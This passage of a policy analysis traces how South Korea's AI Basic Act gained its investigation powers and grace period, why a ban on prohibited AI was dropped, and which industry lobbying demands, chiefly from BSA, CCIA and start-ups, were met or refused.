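The four groups pointed out that the EU fines companies up to 7% of their worldwide annual turnover for prohibited uses of AI. For a company with a turnover of 1 trillion won, that is up to 70 billion won, more than 2,300 times the Korean maximum of 30 million won.

However, these maximums are for different offences. The EU's 7% applies to banned practices, such as social scoring and building face-recognition databases from pictures collected online. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that these bans have applied since February 2025. The Korean Act bans no type of AI, so it has no equivalent offence. For a missing label, the fairer comparison is with the EU's transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. The maximum for breaching those duties is lower, but for large companies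 it still depends on turnover.

South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won for both a start-up and a global platform. A large company may therefore worry more about an order to stop its service than about the fine, because stopping a popular service for even a day could cost it far more.

### How enforcement got into the merged bill

The 11 bills compared in October 2024 had no penalties for neglecting the duties on high-risk AI, although two, by Bae Jun-young and Lee Hun-gi, set penalties for misusing the planned AI policy centre's name. The groups argued that companies would feel no pressure to comply without penalties, and that recommendations from the minister would not be enough.

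The Ministry had replied that penalties needed a social consensus. The groups asked whether the other provisions didn't need one too. They accepted that the duties in the bills were too vague to support penalties, but they wanted the Assembly to make them more precise and add penalties at the same time, even if this took longer.

The Ministry itself added the investigation power, Article 40, on 21 November, the day the subcommittee approved the merged text, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed in One Day*. The Ministry told members that it needed the power for problems such as deepfake crimes, and they reportedly accepted it with little discussion. The five-hour meeting also covered other bills, including a contested one on mobile phone subsidies. An aide to one committee member complained anonymously that the state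 could now investigate companies whenever it wanted.

Deepfakes justify only part of Article 40, which also covers very large models and high-impact AI. The Ministry did not mention either of these in its explanation. The article is also of limited use against deepfake crimes, because the criminal may be only a user of someone else's tool.

In the Judiciary Committee, Park Jun-tae objected that the original text had no such power and called the late addition an undesirable way to make law. The addition was legal, but Park had a point about the process, since even the subcommittee's members first saw one of the bill's strongest powers on the day they approved it.

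The merger therefore addressed only part of the groups' complaint. It gave the Ministry a way to enforce the duties, but left many of them as general as in the earlier bills. The Ministry can make up for some of this by issuing an order that specifies what a particular company must change.

### The grace period

The Ministry has chosen to make little use of these powers so far. On 29 October 2025 Bae Kyung-hoon, Yoo's successor as science minister, told the Science and ICT Committee that start-ups felt great pressure from the investigation clause and that the Ministry was considering a grace period, Asia Business Daily reported. In November the Ministry announced that it would impose no fines for at least a year. Sangeun Lee (2025) reported in *S. Korea* that civil-society groups called the planned regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry said it would harm competitiveness.

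By the time the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the grace period covered investigations as well as fines. The Ministry made an exception for serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. It would therefore probably advise the company in the image generator example instead of investigating it. The company would still be breaking the law, because, as Lee Keun-woo reminds businesses, the duties still apply during the grace period.

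The minimum one-year grace period ends on 22 January 2027, but the Ministry can extend it because it promised "at least" a year. The Ministry has opened a formal review of the Act with industry, academia and civil society, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*. In September 2026 it was revising its guidelines on high-impact AI. The newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported in *"AI 늦출 여유 없다"* (2026) that the Ministry aimed to finish the revision in January and publish the guidelines by the end of June 2027 at the latest. If the revision takes until June and the grace period ends in January, companies could face investigations for several months under guidelines that the Ministry is about to replace.

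## What did industry ask for, and what did it get?

Companies could influence the text of the AI Basic Act only until 26 November 2024, when the Science and ICT Committee approved the merged bill. The wording does not seem to have changed after that. Most of the lobbying on record came later, when companies and trade bodies tried to shape the enforcement decree and delay enforcement.

### The hearing of 24 September 2024

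The committee held its public hearing while the text could still change. Bae Kyung-hoon, then head of LG AI Research, appeared as an expert and asked for a minimal set of standards that the Assembly could amend as public discussion of AI continued, according to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly*. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, wanted the law to contain only the most basic principles for all sectors, with separate rules for each. Many other participants also wanted to limit the law to essentials.

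Yoo Seung-ik, deputy director of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, argued that the law would succeed only with effective enforcement measures. Civic groups feared that a law focused on promoting industry would neglect dangers such as deepfakes. The ruling People Power Party prioritized industrial promotion, while the Democratic Party prioritized safety.

Each side got something it wanted in the merged bill. The bill left many details for later, as Bae had suggested, and included investigations and fines. But there is no evidence that the testimony caused either result. The Ministry already wanted minimal regulation because the country was at an early stage of adopting AI, as the four civil-society groups noted in October. The Ministry itself added the investigation power late in the process.

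Bae, who had asked for minimal standards as an industry witness, succeeded Yoo Sang-im as science minister after the Act had become law. His appointment therefore couldn't have shaped the committee's text, but it put him in charge of enforcing the Act, and he was running the Ministry when it decided on the grace period.

### The dropped ban

Of the 11 bills compared in October 2024, only Kwon Chil-seung's proposed banning any AI. The ban would have covered AI that seriously violates or threatens human dignity, peace and safety, according to the law firm Lee & Ko's comparison, *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI* (2024).

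Under the bill's exceptions, people could still develop and use prohibited AI for any of these purposes, once the National AI Committee had considered the matter:

- to search for crime victims and missing children;
- to prevent a terrorist attack or a substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety;
- to respond to requests from investigating authorities;
- to catch criminals.

The last two exceptions could have covered much of ordinary police work.

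The merged bill contains no ban. Asia Business Daily reported on 22 November, the day after the subcommittee approved the text, that the "Prohibited AI" provisions were excluded because industry was concerned about excessive regulation. This is the most direct evidence that industry influenced the bill, but it is weak because the newspaper named no company, official or document. The article also summarized the definition of high-impact AI poorly, describing it as technology with risks such as leaks of personal information.

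The committee could also have left out the ban simply by following the majority, since ten of the 11 bills had none. Industry's concerns may still have influenced the committee, or influenced members earlier, when they decided what to put in their bills.

Before the vote, the civil-society groups objected to the lack of a ban. They asked whether the Assembly meant to allow social scoring, face-recognition databases built from internet pictures, and predictive policing. Some people thought it was too early for a ban because AI was still developing. The groups replied that companies would resist a ban more strongly once they had built the products, and that letting them develop systems the state might later prohibit would harm industry.

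### Who lobbied in writing before the vote?

No written submission on the 2024 bills from a Korean company or a foreign trade body appears to be public. Companies may have lobbied in private meetings, but the public record doesn't show what they asked for there.

The closest document is a set of comments that BSA (2023), the software industry association, sent to the same committee and the Ministry in February 2023. It addressed a bill by Yoon Doo-hyun in the previous Assembly. The comments show that foreign software companies had a channel to the committee well before the merger, but not that they used it in 2024.

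The best-documented lobbying on the 2024 bills came from the critics. The four groups published an opinion on Jeong Jeom-sig's bill in July and then submitted their longer comparison to parliament, as MLex's *South Korea civil society groups demand AI law contain more safety, security* (2024) reported. They did not get most of what they asked for.

### Complaints after the committee vote

Industry began to criticise the bill in public within days of the vote. On 3 December the news site My Daily reported three main complaints, all from people it did not name:

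- **Vague terms:** Companies could not tell whether their services were high-impact. One industry representative wanted the rules to specify the types and sizes of AI models they covered. Others feared that the category would hold back established industries such as self-driving cars and medical devices.
- **Watermarks:** Marking all AI output would require new technology and cost money, which would be hardest on small firms. Someone in the content industry said compulsory marks could restrict artistic freedom.
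- **Overlapping rules:** Companies could face three layers of regulation: existing laws, the AI Basic Act, and an AI user protection act planned by the Korea Communications Commission, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator.

These industry complaints came too late to affect the committee's text, but they contradict a later statement by APC, an international network of digital-rights groups, that only civil-society organisations had been critical of the Act.

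Some people in industry had few objections to the bill. When the Judiciary Committee approved it on 17 December, one industry representative told Asia Business Daily that there was little disagreement because the bill contained only basic provisions, but that companies would object if later policies turned into regulation. Kim Dong-hwan, chief executive of the AI start-up FortyTwoMaru, wanted the law passed quickly and hoped that talks on copyright, portrait rights and the right to train AI on data would follow, along with subsidies and research funding that allowed for failure. Another start-up wanted the state to set reliability standards and run a certification system.

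Industry's reaction was more negative two weeks later. On 31 December, the Korea Internet Corporations Association's research institute published a paper titled "Promotion Laws That Block Industry: The Paradox of the AI Basic Act". Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development* summarised its arguments. The paper said that the Act lacked clear standards, offered too little support and followed the EU's restrictive approach, while the United States and Japan left companies more freedom. It also said that the bar for Ministry investigations was far too low compared with other laws, because a simple complaint was enough to start one.

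The point about complaints is accurate. But the paper, at least as the newspaper summarised it, overstated the Act's burdens by treating certification and impact assessments as mandatory. The Act only requires operators of high-impact AI to make an effort to obtain certification and carry out impact assessments.

### Article 40 and the grace period

The association's chairman, Park Seong-ho, took these complaints to the Science and ICT Committee on 25 February 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*, Park asked for the promotional parts of the Act to start first and the regulatory parts to follow in stages, with a grace period of about two to three years. Park also wanted the decree to allow more exemptions from labelling. The worry about Article 40 was that a competitor's false report could bring officials to a company's offices. The Ministry had promised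 to use the power as little as possible, but Park asked it to make sure it respected companies' rights.

The Ministry made its first clear concession that spring. When it met small firms and start-ups to discuss the draft decree, it said the decree might allow exceptions to investigations, Asia Business Daily reported on 22 April. One start-up representative objected that without specific criteria, officials could interpret the exceptions however they liked. Another said that a single malicious complaint could destroy a start-up, because start-ups have no legal team and would have to take people off their normal work to respond.

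The draft decree of September 2025 contained two exceptions, which BSA quoted in its October comments. The Ministry could decide not to investigate if:

1. it already had enough material or evidence about the suspected breach; or
2. it judged that the complaint had an improper purpose, such as serving the complainant's private interests or obstructing officials' work.

The first exception doesn't protect an innocent company, because it only lets the Ministry skip a visit when it already has its evidence. The second addresses malicious complaints but leaves the decision to the Ministry, and BSA objected that the draft had no criteria for making it. Read literally, the second exception would also let the Ministry turn away victims who have a private interest in complaining, such as someone whose face appears in a deepfake or whom an AI system wrongly rejected for a loan.

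The grace period gave companies more than these exceptions did. In this case there is direct evidence of industry influence, because Bae cited the pressure on start-ups when telling the committee that the Ministry was considering a grace period.

Whether Park got the two to three years depends on whether the count starts at promulgation or when the Act takes effect. The Ministry announced in December 2024 that the Act would take effect about a year after promulgation, and the grace period adds at least one more year, so companies have at least two years between promulgation and the first ordinary fines. But Park knew about the first year when making the request, and may have wanted two to three years on top of it.

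### What the foreign trade bodies wanted from the decree

BSA, whose members include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, Adobe and SAP, sent the Ministry its first detailed requests on the decree in March 2025 (BSA, 2025). CCIA, a Washington trade association for technology companies, commented on the draft that autumn. Both wanted the Ministry to regulate specific risky uses of AI and to put more of the duties on the businesses that deploy it, because developers often can't know how customers use a general-purpose model.

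**High-impact AI.** BSA feared that the Ministry would classify systems by industry alone, which would make a hospital's spam filter high-impact. It asked for a list of specific uses, centred on systems that make important decisions about people. The Ministry's two-step test largely addresses this concern. In October BSA praised the drafts for their more specific guidance on the category, but it still wanted the decree to make clear that the duties apply to complete AI systems, not to the models inside them.

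The trade bodies disagreed about the rule on shared duties, which lets a business rely on a developer's work if the business doesn't substantially change the system. BSA wanted the Ministry to delete the rule, arguing that businesses routinely adapt AI to their needs and would not know when they had changed a system enough to become developers themselves. CCIA (2025) kept the rule in its own proposed wording, and the Ministry also kept it.

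In March BSA asked the Ministry not to require visible watermarks, which it said spoil content and are easy to remove. It recommended C2PA, an open standard that attaches a record of a file's origin and edits. The Ministry's draft guideline then named hidden C2PA data as one way to comply with the labeling requirement. This closely matches BSA's request, but C2PA had other supporters, and the Ministry could have chosen it without BSA's advice.

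The November draft of the decree was less favourable to industry. It still accepted machine-readable marks on ordinary output, but companies that used them also had to tell people at least once, in text or speech, that AI had made the content. In December, BSA asked for a return to the September wording. It said that "at least once" was unclear for a service that produces content continuously, and that people would start to ignore repeated warnings. The extra notice may matter less than BSA suggested, since Article 31(1) already requires businesses to tell users that a product runs on generative AI.

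BSA also wanted an exemption for minor edits, such as adjusting brightness or removing background noise. Its examples included a photographer who blurs number plates and a journalist who uses AI to subtitle a press conference. The EU's AI Act exempts AI that helps with standard editing, so the Korean rules are stricter on this point.

BSA changed its position on using computing power to identify very large models. In March it asked for a suitably high threshold and criticised the EU's figure of 10^25 operations as too low. The Ministry chose 10^26, ten times as high. By October BSA wanted the Ministry to reconsider whether to use computing power at all, because it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

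CCIA wanted to abolish the threshold too. It pointed out that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would escape the rules because its training used less computing power, even though it performed about as well as models the rules would cover. CCIA also argued that the threshold would mainly affect American companies and could conflict with South Korea's commitments under World Trade Organization rules and its free trade agreement with the United States. The DeepSeek example is a good argument against using computing power to measure risk, but it is weaker evidence of discrimination because the threshold is the same for every country's models.

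**Investigations.** BSA asked that officials be required to have clear evidence of a breach and a court order before investigating under Article 40. It warned that a complaint alone could expose data centres and research laboratories to inspection, and that this could put companies off investing in South Korea. In December it was still asking for court approval of on-site inspections, because the draft did not require it.

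**Delay.** CCIA asked the Ministry to delay enforcement for at least six months, and preferably a year, because companies would have little time between the final rules and the start date. BSA went further in October 2025 and asked for an amendment to suspend the Act's duties on businesses. In December it argued that a grace period for fines was not enough, because the duties would still be binding and the Ministry could still demand documents, inspect offices and order changes, all of which could damage a company's reputation. The Ministry had said that the grace period would in practice have the same effect as suspending the rules. It never suspended them, but it did extend the grace period to investigations, which addressed part of BSA's objection.

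The lobbying has continued since the Act took effect. In August 2026, BSA asked for a delay to the notice on very large models, arguing that companies might otherwise prepare for duties that would soon change.

### The survey of 101 AI companies

A survey in December 2025, shortly before the Act took effect, supported the start-ups' case. Startup Alliance, an organisation that supports start-ups, surveyed 101 AI companies, and only 2% (two companies) said they were preparing a response plan. Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* reports that 48.5% (49 companies) did not know the law's details and were unprepared, while another 48.5% knew about the law but were not responding adequately.

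The survey is good evidence that many start-ups were unprepared, but it isn't a reliable measure of the whole industry. The newspaper did not report how Startup Alliance chose the companies or how many declined to answer. Startup Alliance was also campaigning for clearer rules. A company without a plan would not necessarily break the law, since some AI companies have few duties under it.

The Ministry was partly responsible for the poor result. The decree was still a draft at the time of the survey, and the final guidelines came out only the day before the Act took effect. At one start-up, the only employee handling policy had 420 pages of rules and guidelines to read. Some start-ups were reluctant to use the Ministry's help desk because they would have to hand over internal information. Others had begun to treat their products as high-impact just in case.

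Startup Alliance presented the results on 6 January 2026 at a National Assembly meeting it held with Hwang Jung-a, who had sponsored one of the 19 bills. Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act* reported that Jung Ji-eun, chief executive of the company KODIT, called it excessive to hold AI businesses responsible when users remove a watermark.

Start-ups had raised the same problem with the Ministry in April 2025. They wanted the provider closest to the final audience to be responsible for labels. The Ministry's draft guideline put the duty on the business that provides the AI product to its user. That helped developers whose models other companies build into products, but not a start-up that supplies an editing tool to a film company, because the film company is its user.

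### Demands and outcomes

The table lists industry's main demands. "Refused" means the rules do not contain what industry asked for, even if nobody formally rejected it. "Match" means the result fits the demand, but there is no direct evidence that the demand caused it.

| Demand | Who and when | Outcome | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal standards, with details later | Bae Kyung-hoon, September 2024 | Partly met in the bill | Match; the Ministry also wanted minimal regulation |
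| No ban on certain AI | Unnamed companies, by November 2024 | Met in the bill | One press report |
| Clearer definition of high-impact AI | Unnamed companies and the Korea Internet Corporations Association, December 2024 | Partly met later by guidelines | Match |
| Grace period of two to three years | Korea Internet Corporations Association, February 2025 | Partly met: at least one year | Minister cited pressure on start-ups |
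| Limits on investigations | Korea Internet Corporations Association, February 2025; start-ups, April 2025 | Partly met by the draft decree and the grace period | Ministry offered exceptions at a meeting with start-ups |
| Court order before investigations | BSA, March 2025 | Refused | None |
| High computing-power threshold | BSA, March 2025 | Met by decree | Match |
| Hidden marks instead of visible labels | BSA, March 2025 | Met by decree for ordinary output, refused for realistic fakes | Close match; draft guideline named C2PA |
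| Domestic agents only for foreign businesses that deploy high-impact AI | BSA, March 2025 | Refused | None |
| Labelling by the provider closest to the audience | Start-ups, April 2025 | Refused | None |
| No computing-power threshold | BSA and CCIA, October 2025 | Refused | None |
| No labels for minor edits | BSA, October 2025 | Refused so far; a bill of July 2026 would exempt simple editing | None |
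| Enforcement delayed by 6 to 12 months | CCIA, October 2025 | Met by the grace period | Match |
| Suspension of the duties themselves | BSA, October and December 2025 | Refused | None |
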